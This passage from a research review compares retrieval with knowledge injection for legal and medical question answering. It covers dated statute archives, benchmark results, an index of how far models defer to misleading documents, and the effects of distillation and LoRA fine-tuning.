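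Amendments also cause a problem because an amending act usually states only the new wording. The full text in force on a given day may not appear in any single official document, so someone has to apply each amendment in order to construct it. Repeals are even harder to find by similarity search, because an act that abolishes a section may give only the section's number and so share few words with a question about its subject.

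Searching by date requires a record of every version of every section, with the day it took effect and the day it ended. For a question about date *t*, the system keeps only the versions for which

start date ≤ *t* < end date

and ranks those by similarity. The NitiBench+ collection works this way and contains 394,943 dated texts of 106,041 Thai sections.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues used it to measure how much worse models perform when given the wrong version of the law. They gave 13 open-weight models the sections the court had cited, once in the version in force at the time and once in the current version.

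| Change since the decision | Cases | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 487 | 0.01 |
| New wording, same rule | 331 | 0.00 |
| New rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| Section repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The models were clearly using the text, since they lost points only when the rule had changed or disappeared. The size of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. For example, a 1999 amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced the words "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", and a group of buyers lost their protection. In the repealed cases, there was often no current text to supply, so the 0.79 also reflects the effect of having no text at all.

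These losses are small on a ten-point scale, but other measures would hardly have detected them, because most of the harm was in the reasoning. When the rule had changed, the models' citations matched the court's almost as well as before. Verdicts also changed little. With the current text, the share of answers that agreed with the court fell from 59.2% to 57.6% for amended sections and from 58.4% to 53.9% for repealed ones.

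The researchers checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cite at least one provision that has since changed. They also examined 53 legal test sets from 19 jurisdictions, and none graded whether a model had used the right version of a provision.

Restricting the search tool to law in force at the time recovered 0.11 points on amended sections and 0.47 on repealed ones. It couldn't recover more because the search still found the court's sections only 48% of the time, up from 40% with an index of current law.

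Someone also has to choose which date's law to search. NitiBench+ uses the date of the decision, but courts often judge a past event under the law in force when it happened. Some of the Thai cases rest on sections that no longer applied when the court ruled, and a search limited to the law on the decision date could miss those sections. A tax adviser faces the same choice when a client asks this year about a return from five years ago.

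### Following the structure of a statute

A legal provision may also depend on text elsewhere in the same act or another. De Martim's example is item VI(b) of Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution, which reads in part "religious entities and temples of any cult". The rule itself is in the opening words of the article and of item VI, which forbid governments to tax the entities that follow. A search system that cuts documents into passages of equal length can return the fragment without those words, whereas one that stores the article as a tree can attach every higher level automatically.

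*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies links between documents in South Korean fire-safety law, where an act leaves details to a decree, a rule and a technical standard. For example, whether a storey counts as "windowless" depends on the area of its openings relative to its floor area. The fire-safety decree sets the ratio, but a decree on buildings defines floor area. A question about fire safety may not resemble that definition.

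Their system runs an ordinary similarity search, then raises the ranking of any provisions that the results cite. With one search model, this increased the share of relevant provisions among the first ten results from 48.7% to 53.3%. With a better model, the share rose only from 53.8% to 54.7%, so following citations helps but is far from solving the problem.

Chae and colleagues also tested what happens when the search misses the deciding provision. They gave five models multiple-choice questions that depend on two linked provisions, but withheld the second one, so the correct choice was "Cannot be determined with the given information". GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time, and the other four models 43–54%. Further training on legal text made two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had both provisions or neither, but less likely to choose this answer when one was missing.

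The test is strict because it counts even a correct answer from memory as a failure. Without any provisions, the models answered 56–67% of the questions correctly, so some of the answers counted as failures were probably correct. A lawyer would still want to know that an answer had no source in the prompt.

A model's memory can help with the search, as in the Yale-led medical study. In *KoBLEX*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a model write out the Korean provisions it thought would apply and used these drafts only as search queries. The final answer relied on the real text the search returned. With GPT-4o, this raised the match between retrieved and correct provisions by 37.9 points over a single ordinary search. GPT-4o had also drafted the 226 test questions from real provisions, which may have made its guesses unusually good queries. But the method is sensible, because the model's memory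 of a statute only has to be accurate enough to find the exact text.

Even a complete archive of dated statutes can miss a change in the law. The Brazilian constitution's wording on the presumption of innocence has stayed the same since 1988, but the way the country's highest court interprets it has changed. In 1991, the court allowed prison sentences to begin after a second court had upheld a conviction. It prohibited this in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and prohibited it again in 2019. De Martim proposes recording such rulings as dated events attached to the provision, so that a search for 2017 returns both the text and the court's interpretation at the time. De Martim doesn't test this design. Legal experts would also have to maintain the record, because a later law can override an earlier one without mentioning it.

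### Tests of commercial research tools

Legal publishers began selling retrieval-based assistants as a solution to invented citations. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues in the Stanford group found that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 hallucinated on more than half of legal queries. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025), from the same group, reported the first test of commercial legal tools with retrieval. According to Manrique and colleagues, the products tested, including Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, gave incorrect answers 17% to 33% of the time. Retrieval reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The models behind those products are now several generations old, so current error rates can't be inferred from these percentages.

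In a newer test, *VLAIR* (2025), the AI evaluation company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT, and to lawyers working without generative AI. Accuracy made up half of the score. All four products beat the lawyers and finished within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's press release on Business Wire reports 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. With only 200 questions, a four-point gap between products could easily be due to chance.

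The products did less well when a question covered several jurisdictions or depended on specific citations, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*. That fits the Colombian and Japanese results, where models had trouble with exact sources.

The result is weak evidence about the tools most lawyers use. All the market leaders were missing from the test, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that at least one major vendor took part and then declined to have its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to be the better ones. The test also compared whole products, so, like the comparisons of medical assistants, it can't show how much retrieval contributed.

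A law firm can check in a few minutes whether a tool takes dates into account by asking it the same question about a date before an amendment and a date after it. For example, a tool for Brazilian law should answer that the constitution's list of social rights didn't include housing in 1999 but did in 2001, and it should cite the amendment that added it.

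## Medicine and law compared on the same test

The medical and legal results so far come from tests with different models, questions and marking, so they can't show whether law depends more on supplied text than medicine does. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues at the University of Bologna gave the same seven models questions from both fields. They argue that success in medicine doesn't carry over to law, where rules are tied to a place and a period.

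The medical questions came from MedQA, and the legal questions came from LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 four-option questions built for the study. Each legal question covers a pair of EU acts in which one repeals, corrects, extends or otherwise affects the other. One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, after a new regulation had repealed an earlier one. The new regulation applied to saithe, but a separate, older regulation still applied to herring.

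Each model answered with no text, with correct text and with misleading text. The correct text in law was the two acts, and in medicine it was a set of passages written by another language model. Gemini 3 Flash produced the misleading text by rewriting the correct text to point towards a wrong option without stating it. In the herring example, it added the word "UNIFORM" to the new regulation's title, inserted a clause applying the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moved the provisions on herring elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

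| Model | Medicine, no text | Medicine, correct text | Medicine, misleading text | Law, no text | Law, correct text | Law, misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 64.1 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 67.6 | 68.8 | 13.0 | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 |
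| GPT-OSS 20B | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

(Gemini's scores on the seven types of legal relation fit 85 or 86 questions each, not the 161 in the full set, so it probably answered only about half of the legal questions.)

### The study's indices

Gemini's context gap was 2.8 points in medicine and 27.0 in law. But it had less room to improve in medicine, so Molfetta and colleagues calculate a *grounding inefficiency index*:

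index = 1 − (score with correct text − closed-book score) / (1 − closed-book score)

The fraction is the share of the possible improvement that the text produced, so the index equals the error rate with the text divided by the error rate without it. In medicine, Gemini's error rate fell from 13.1% to 10.3%, which is 2.8 of a possible 13.1 points, or about 21%, and gives an index of 0.79. In law, it fell from 29.5% to 2.5%, which is 27.0 of a possible 29.5 points, or about 92%, and gives an index of 0.08. The other models show the same pattern, with shares between 2% and 15% in medicine and between 40% and 80% in law.

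Two further indices measure the effect of misleading text, and they simplify in the same way:

parametric override index = closed-book error rate / error rate with misleading text

citation sycophancy index = error rate with correct text / error rate with misleading text

*Sycophancy* here means deferring to a source even when it is wrong. A low value on either index is meant to indicate that a model defers easily. On the legal questions, the sycophancy index fell from 0.47 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.09 for GPT-OSS 120B, and Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models are more deferential.

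Most of that fall comes from GPT-OSS making better use of the correct text. With correct text, Llama got 32.0% of the questions wrong and GPT-OSS got 7.5% wrong. With misleading text, the figures were 68.2% and 86.6%. The index fell by a factor of 5.4, with better use of the correct text accounting for a factor of 4.3 and greater susceptibility to misleading text for only 1.3. A model can therefore look resistant to false sources because it can't make good use of true ones. The plain scores with misleading text are easier to interpret. In law, they tend to fall with size, but in medicine the two GPT-OSS models did far better than the smaller models.

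### Why the medical passages helped so little

Molfetta and colleagues take the small gains in medicine as a sign that the models already have clinical knowledge firmly in their weights. That could explain Gemini's result, but Llama 3.1 8B missed 37.4% of the medical questions without the passages and gained only 1.1 points with them. If prior knowledge were the only reason for the small gains, the weaker models should have gained much more than the stronger ones.

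The passages are part of the problem. They come from *To Generate or to Retrieve?* (Frisoni, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2024), which used PMC-LLaMA-13B, a small medical model, to write five passages for each question. For three of the five, the prompt included the answer options but did not show which one was correct. No human expert checked the passages. They raised Llama 2's score on MedQA by 15.7 points but Llama 3's by only 2.5, so they were already becoming less useful as models improved.

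The passages were also less reliable on questions where a model needed help. When Frisoni and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check them, the passages supported the correct answer for 93% of a sample of questions that a model had answered correctly, but for only 59% of a sample it had answered wrongly. Molfetta and colleagues chose these passages because they had scored better than retrieved ones, and treat them as an upper limit on what text can add. But an old 13-billion-parameter model wrote them, so they are unlikely to set that limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

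However, better passages might not have changed the result much. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that giving a 4-billion-parameter model passages from a textbook-style collection did not significantly improve its score on the full MedQA test. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found no consistent gain on such exams even with large models. MedQA mainly tests reasoning, and its answers have been public since 2020.

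### Why the legal texts helped so much

Molfetta and colleagues designed LEGAL-LINK-EU so that models would need the documents to answer its questions. They instructed the model that wrote the questions to avoid any that a person could answer from legal knowledge alone. Each question had to combine provisions from both acts and, where possible, depend on an exact date or threshold. This design should produce a large context gap, and a medical question set written to the same instructions would probably have one too.

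The models' high scores without the documents are more surprising. Gemini scored 70.5%, which under the guessing formula given earlier would mean that it answered 61% of the questions without guessing. Its weights seem unlikely to hold so many details of old EU regulations. Gemini may have inferred some answers from the options or from the questions, which average 109 words and describe a scenario in detail. In a separate test on MMLU's international law questions, it chose the right option 84.3% of the time without seeing the question.

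MMLU is a better basis for comparing the medical and legal knowledge in the models' weights, because its questions in both fields come from the same kind of exam and don't depend on supplied documents. Molfetta and colleagues paired three legal subjects with three medical ones. The table gives closed-book scores for two of the models.

| Legal subject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Medical subject | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B |
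|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisprudence | 89.8 | 82.4 | Clinical knowledge | 90.7 | 86.5 |
| International law | 90.1 | 83.5 | Anatomy | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| Professional law | 82.1 | 66.9 | Professional medicine | 94.9 | 95.7 |

Gemini's scores are nearly equal in two of the pairs, though the clues in the options probably raise its score in international law. Professional law is clearly harder than professional medicine for both models. Gemini's scores for legal subjects differ by up to 8 points, so the type of legal question matters as well as the field.

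### Misleading text in medicine and law

When given misleading text, four of the seven models (both Qwen models, Llama and Mistral) did worse in medicine than in law, so not all models are especially easy to mislead about law. The difference for Qwen3 8B is only 1.4 points and could be chance, but the differences for the other three range from 6.5 to 19.9 points.

Five of the seven models lost more points in medicine than in law, compared with their closed-book scores. Gemini, for example, lost 68.1 points in medicine and 56.5 in law. The other two, both GPT-OSS models, lost more in law. Molfetta and colleagues use one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, to graph how accuracy falls as Gemini 3 Flash alters more of the text, so the graph shows a steeper decline in law that most of the other models may not share.

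A low score with misleading text also means different things in the two fields. Suppose a model reads the altered fishing regulation and answers that it governs both saithe and herring. It has read the text correctly, since a regulation with that wording might well apply to both. The model could detect the change only if it remembered the real 1983 regulation. A false account of how a disease works, however, may contradict much of the other medicine the model knows. In that case, a model that accepts the account has ignored evidence in its own weights.

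The prompts also differed. Both included a warning that the text might be misleading, but the legal prompt also had an instruction to analyse how one act affected the other. The medical prompt had a more explicit warning that the passages might be partly incorrect or irrelevant. This should have made models rely less on the passages, but four of them did worse in medicine.

### Four causes of the difference

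MedQA and LEGAL-LINK-EU differ in how often their facts appear in training text, and in whether the answers depend on the country, change over time or require exact wording. Any of these differences could help explain why the legal texts helped more, but questions within medicine and within law also differ in each of these ways.

| Possible cause | Medical question likely to need a document | Legal question a model can probably answer from memory |
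|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | What to try next in a case like one that a single report describes | What negligence means in English law |
| Jurisdiction | At what age a particular country starts breast screening | Whether a treaty binds the states that ratify it |
| Change over time | Whether a drug's current label allows it at a given level of kidney function | Which branch of government passes US federal laws |
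| Exact wording | How a drug's label phrases a warning | What a confidentiality clause generally does |

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a medical test that resembles LEGAL-LINK-EU. GPT-5.2 turned rarely cited reports of unusual cases into questions about what a doctor should do when the standard options have run out. Claude 4 Opus then changed details such as the patient's age, and physicians approved 639 of the questions. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% with retrieved articles, closing about 59% of the gap to a perfect score. The search collection included the reports behind the questions, which made the task easier, but LEGAL-LINK-EU also supplies its source documents.

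**Exact wording.** Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, found the opposite pattern in German public law, where supplying the text helped only a little. Models wrote full legal opinions on 81 unpublished practice cases. The reference solutions cite an average of 52 provisions, while the facts of the case cite only four, so the models had to work out most of the relevant law themselves. Supplying the statutes that the reference solution cited raised the scores of seven models by only 2 to 6 points out of 100. None of the 32 models tested without retrieval scored above 76.4, so even 6 points is at most about a quarter of the possible improvement. (In NitiBench+, the court's sections also delivered about a quarter of the possible improvement for Claude Fable 5.1.)

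Zubaer and colleagues separately asked the models to recite 200 provisions from memory. The models that recited more accurately also wrote better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. If exact wording were what the weaker models lacked, supplying it should have helped them more. A model that has seen a provision often enough to recite it has probably also read more commentary on how to apply it. Larger models may also be better at both tasks.

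**Jurisdiction.** Although the German cases concern the law of one country, the best models handled them fairly well from memory. A country's law can be well represented in the weights if its legal literature is large. Medicine has national rules too. The US advisory panel now recommends mammograms from age 40, while England's screening programme starts at about 50. A model with both ages in its weights can still give the wrong one if the question doesn't mention the country.

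**Change over time.** The difficulty in LEGAL-LINK-EU is knowing which act applied on a given day. The newness of the acts can't explain much of the result, because half of them date from about 2005 or earlier. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that current models lack the logic to work out which act applied, citing Llama's score of 62.1% on questions where a new act implicitly repealed an old one. But Llama scored the same on explicit repeals, and six of the seven models did at least as well on implicit repeals as on explicit ones. Gemini scored 98.8% on both. A capable model can usually work out which act applies when the right two are in the prompt, but in practice a search system has to find both first.

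LEGAL-LINK-EU combines all four features because many of its questions concern obscure provisions of EU law whose effect depends on a date and on precise wording. Most MedQA questions are about common diseases that are treated similarly in many countries. Comparing the two sets therefore can't show which feature matters, or whether law itself makes a difference apart from these features.

### A fairer comparison

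A fair test would hold these features constant and vary only the field. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) partly does this. It used one automated system to write 6,000 short-answer questions from authoritative sources in six fields, including health and law, and tested the models closed-book. The best accuracy in the 2025 paper was 39%. On Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard for the test, it is 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

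These results don't show whether models know more about medicine than law, because the published scores for each field only compare models with one another. Jackson and colleagues also used models' answers to make sure the questions were difficult enough. If models know one field better, this may have removed more of its easy questions. The researchers generally excluded questions that relied on the details of a particular source, but allowed legal questions to depend on section numbers. The test also has no open-book condition.

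A better design would start from real documents in both fields, such as drug labels and clinical guidelines for medicine and statutes and regulations for law. Doctors and lawyers would write short-answer questions from them, which avoids the clues that multiple-choice options give, and record whether each answer is rare, specific to one country, recently changed or dependent on exact wording. These four features make 16 combinations, so 30 questions for each combination in each field would make a test of 960 questions.

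Every model would answer them under four conditions, with the same prompt in both fields:

1. with no document;
2. with the correct document;
3. with an unrelated document of the same length;
4. with a copy of the correct document in which the tester has changed one fact.

Half of the changes should be plausible, such as a different filing deadline or a lower dose limit on one ward. The other half should contradict facts the model should have learned in training. The tester should score the two groups separately, because following the document is reasonable in the first group but a mistake in the second.

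The tester could then estimate how much each feature contributes to the gain from the correct document:

gain = a + b·law + c₁·rare + c₂·local + c₃·changed + c₄·exact wording

Each feature is 1 if it applies to the question and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient b is the extra gain in law when the other features are the same. If b is close to zero, the four features explain the difference between the fields. If b is large, law has some further property that matters, such as ranking one source above another. With 480 questions per field, the standard error of b would be roughly 3 points, which is small enough to detect anything close to the 24-point difference between Gemini's gains in the Bologna study.

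Even if b were zero, a law firm might need retrieval more often than a hospital, because more of its questions could be local, recently changed or dependent on exact wording. The balanced test can't show this, so each organisation would have to use a random sample of its own questions to weight the results.

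## Putting missing knowledge into the weights

Suppose a hospital samples its staff's questions and finds that many depend on a rule book that wasn't in the model's training data. The hospital can put the book in every prompt, but *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that the knowledge then stays outside the weights, and the software has to supply it again for each query. The alternative is to train the model further.

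*Continued pretraining* trains the model to predict the next token, as in its original pretraining, but on the hospital's documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* usually means training on questions about the documents paired with correct answers. *Distillation* trains the model to answer without the documents in its prompt as it already does with them there.

Most researchers train an *adapter*, a set of extra weights, and leave the original weights alone. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

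W′ = W + BA

The *rank* is the number of columns in B, and an adapter with a higher rank can store more. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

### How distillation works

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher has the document in its prompt and the adapter switched off. The student has the adapter switched on and no document. Training minimises

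loss = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

where N is the number of tokens in the answer, *i* runs over those tokens, and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. P(v) is the teacher's probability for token *v* at that position, and Q(v) is the student's. This quantity is the *KL divergence*, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

One training step on the paracetamol policy would look like this:

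1. The model reads the policy and writes a question ("What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol on Ward 7?") and an answer ("The maximum is 3 grams").
2. The teacher processes the policy, the question and the answer, and the software records its probabilities at each position in the answer.
3. The student processes the question and answer without the policy.
4. The software computes the loss and adjusts the adapter to reduce it.

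Here are made-up probabilities for the token after "The maximum is":

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push on the student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 0.90 | 0.05 | +0.85 |
| "4" | 0.05 | 0.90 | −0.85 |
| Another number | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The loss at this position is 2.46. The push on each score is the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the step makes "3" more likely and "4" less likely for this ward.

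Ordinary fine-tuning treats the written answer as the only right one. Even if "The limit is" would have been just as good an opening, fine-tuning makes "maximum" more likely and "limit" less likely, although the policy has nothing to do with that choice. In distillation, the teacher and student already assign the same probabilities to the opening words, so the training step doesn't change them. Kujanpää and colleagues argue that this makes learning more efficient and reduces forgetting.

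### Distillation compared with retrieval

Kujanpää and colleagues tested this on four collections: Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Each had about 200 documents and 1,000 test questions. Working only from the documents, the models wrote 30 training questions for every test question. For comparison, a retrieval system put the seven best-matching documents into the prompt. The researchers also used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two paragraphs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first three rows are averages over the four collections.

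| Model and test | Original model | Fine-tuned on answers | Distilled | Retrieval | Distilled, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, four collections | 35.6 | 80.7 | 88.4 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, four collections | 31.6 | 81.8 | 87.7 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, four collections | 22.5 | 72.5 | 79.2 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 53.0 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

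Distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison, and for Llama it nearly matched retrieval on simple questions. Retrieval was still clearly better with the smallest model and on HotpotQA. Continued pretraining on the documents did much worse, averaging 46.5% for Llama. Distillation scaled up to 200 training questions per test question reached about 90.5%, slightly above retrieval.

The test was easy for both methods. The search covered only about 200 documents, and the researchers gave Llama an unusually large adapter, of rank 1,024, to store at most 370,000 tokens of text. A hospital's whole archive would be harder to search or store in an adapter.

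### Learning to apply rules

Staff need to apply a rule book as well as look things up in it, and one case may involve several rules. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) adapts distillation to such material. It splits the text into separate rules, has a model pick a few that could apply together, and writes a case to fit them. It then checks every rule against the case and gives the teacher model only those that apply, while the student model receives only the case. The researchers have to supply just three sample questions.

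One test gave a shop's 30 discount rules and asked for the price of a basket of goods. After training on about 8,000 generated cases, Qwen3-8B got 36% of the prices right. It got 30% right when the teacher saw all 30 rules every time, and 3% when trained on the three sample questions alone. SIEVE's best result was 37.7% better, in relative terms, than the original model's with the rules in its prompt. But the trained model still got more than 60% of the prices wrong, which makes it too inaccurate for a shop to use.

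Another test used about 20,000 tokens of basketball rules on player trades. After training on 16,000 generated cases, the model roughly matched the original model with the rules in its prompt. On a 50,000-token grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, training helped, but less than putting the book in the prompt.

Training can't help much if the model fails even with the text in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B priced only 4.5% of the baskets correctly with the discount rules in its prompt, and 3.4% after training. Distillation mainly teaches a model to do without the document what it can already do with it, so a team should measure the context gap before training.

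### Adding facts one after another

*Cortex*, the paper that defines the context gap, scores training by how much of the gap it closes:

share recovered = (trained model without the text − original without the text) / context gap

It also records how much of its other performance the model keeps. Like the previous two methods, it uses questions and answers that the model writes itself. Its loss also compares the teacher's and student's activations in each layer. It trains only new weights in the *feed-forward* part of each layer, which processes each position separately, because training attention as well lowered both scores.

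Zhang and colleagues added 50 changed facts to Qwen2.5-14B, one at a time. At the end, the model had recovered 88.9% of the context gap and kept 99.8% of its original performance on other tests. The best competing method, ROME, which edits selected weights directly, recovered 28.5%.

But when Zhang and colleagues combined these 50 facts into a single prompt, the facts took up only 809 tokens, which cost almost nothing to send. The model was also much better at repeating a fact than at using it, answering 95.3% of direct questions correctly but only 49.4% of questions that needed a further inference. A second version of the method scored 30.7% on the inference questions.

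Adding new facts can also lower accuracy on old ones, even though each update leaves the earlier adapters unchanged. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues keep the old questions, have the model answer them again before each update, and mix them into the new training data. With this *replay*, accuracy on a fact stayed above 96% after 25 later updates. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% for one version of the method and 8.0% for the other.

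The paper also tested the documentation of 15 Python packages that were new at the time. GPT-OSS-20B closed 91–93% of the gap when a separate copy of the model learned each package, but only 45–59% when one copy learned all 15.

To avoid a training run for every document, some researchers train a second network once to read a text and output an adapter. *Internalizer* (2026) builds such a network for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a similar system called Doc-to-LoRA recovered 95% of the gap for single facts but 24% for a batch of 50. So far, the approach seems better suited to one short document than to a manual.

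### Overnight training compared with summaries

Coding assistants often summarise a long conversation when it no longer fits in the context window. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared summarising with training an adapter overnight. They generated conversations about ten software projects, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, and wrote 1,146 questions about them.

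In the summary condition, a model cut the conversation to a sixth of its length, and the researchers added a new conversation on the same project. They did this three times. In the training condition, Claude Sonnet 4 listed the facts in all the conversations and wrote about 20 short exchanges for each. The researchers trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on these exchanges and tested it with no conversation in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the first conversation.

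| Condition | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the prompt | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| After three summaries | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| After training | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Whole first conversation in the prompt | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The paper calls the first column "semantic" memory, which in psychology usually means general knowledge. Here it means a user's standing preferences, such as wanting the model to change only what was asked for. The summaries lost more of the project facts because a summary is more likely to keep such an instruction than a database address.

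Repeated summarising is a weak baseline, though. Putting the whole conversation in the prompt did better overall than training, and all four conversations together come to roughly 240,000 tokens, which would fit easily into a current million-token window. Dennis and colleagues didn't test searching the old conversations or measure whether the adapters damaged the model's general abilities. Their training may also have had an advantage, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training exchanges, extracted the test questions and marked the answers.

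### Reciting a fact and using it

How well a fact sticks depends on the training task. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, took 126 facts about events of 2024 and turned them into four kinds of exercise. Separate copies of each model trained on each kind, and then answered reworded questions about the facts. Jan and colleagues report that models retained 48% of the facts after question answering, 32% after filling in blanks, 20% after converting text to a structured format called JSON, and 17% after translation. (The five models in their main table actually average 53% for question answering.)

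They explain the difference by how deeply the exercise makes a model engage with the content. A simpler explanation is that a translation prompt already contains the fact in French, so the model can produce it in English by reading the prompt, and storing it in the weights would do little to reduce the loss. A question or a fill-in-the-blank exercise leaves the fact out, so the model can only reduce its loss by learning it. Practice at answering questions will also have helped on a test made of questions.

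Even the models trained on questions had trouble applying the facts in broader contexts. Jan and colleagues had people write questions that required this for each fact, and accuracy fell from 45–61% to 21–30%. Larger models scored higher on direct questions, with 38% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 72% for one with 72 billion, but they also did worse in broader contexts.

In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model that updated its weights while in use scored 0.80 on 100 facts when they were in its prompt and 0.30 after it wrote them into its weights. Writing four worked examples of a legal task into the weights in the same way made no difference.

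Training may be better at teaching habits than facts. *Exploring different approaches to customize language models for domain-specific text-to-code generation* (Freire, Andaló and Detlefsen, 2026) trained small models on about 20,000 exercises for each of three kinds of Python programming. On most tasks, this gave more accurate code than putting examples in the prompt, and the code was closer to the library's usual style. Similarly, further training taught the Thai legal models little law but changed how they used the text they received.

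### What training can damage

A model can lose some of what it already knew when it learns something new. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B between one and 3,000 new facts, then retested it on 21,036 questions. Before training, the model had answered 2,732 of these correctly under every prompt they tried. After learning ten new facts, it never answered 409 of those 2,732 correctly.

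The number of forgotten facts rose unevenly, from 5 after one new fact to 314 after a hundred. In the runs with 500 new facts, which also included some known facts as practice material, it was 802 or 1,134. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, tended to fall as the researchers added facts.

The model also became overconfident. It had originally declined to answer 15% of the questions, but after training on ten or more facts it almost never declined. In the runs with ten new facts, it answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times. For a hospital, losing the refusals could be worse than forgetting some facts, because staff would no longer get a warning when the model lacks the answer.

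These settings were harsh, as Pletenev and colleagues adjusted the weights in steps a hundred times larger than Kujanpää and colleagues did. Distillation did less damage than ordinary fine-tuning. It lowered Llama-3-8B's average on six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, from 38.3% to 34.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 31.9%. When half of the training examples were general requests on which the student had to match the original model, the average recovered to 37.2%. *Inject, Align, Recover* (2026) restores old abilities in a separate stage. After training on the documents and on questions, it merges the trained model with the original and picks a balance between new knowledge and old abilities.

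Correcting a fact in a prompt takes one edit, but correcting it in the weights takes another training run and may leave traces of the old value. Suppressing knowledge is harder still. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about particular subjects, scores fell by 9 to 20 points on related subjects that the training was meant to leave unaffected. Each time a rule book is revised, the cleanest approach is probably to discard the adapter and train a new one from scratch on the new edition.

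An answer from the weights also comes without a passage that a nurse or lawyer could check. If the model adds a quotation, the quotation may be false. The Canadian legal model made up most of its quotations when the researchers withheld the statute. A hospital could search for a source afterwards, but then it would be running a retrieval system as well.

### Models trained to know less

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, tried the opposite approach. They wanted a model that could process text well but stored few facts that could conflict with a document. Before pretraining, their software replaced names with labels such as PERSON184, keeping each label the same within a document and reassigning labels for the next. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on the original text. The figures below are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters,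 trained on 20 billion tokens in the first two rows and 10 billion in the others.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (LAMA), no text | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| The same questions, with the text | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| Search-style questions, with retrieved passages | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Share of those questions it declined to answer | 11 | 19 |

The knowledgeless model also scored higher when the search had missed the right passage, at 62.7 compared with 54.3. This is when a legal or medical assistant most needs to detect that its source doesn't contain the answer.

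The fall from 33.8 to 3.7 is less informative than it looks, because the software also masks the names in the test questions. The model has to say where PERSON1 was born without being told who PERSON1 is, which nobody could do from memory. The gains with text in the prompt are better evidence, and they held for all seven combinations of model and training set.

Cohen and colleagues tested models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained them on at most 20 billion tokens of text, and fine-tuned each one separately for every test. Nobody has shown that the benefit holds in a model large enough for professional work.

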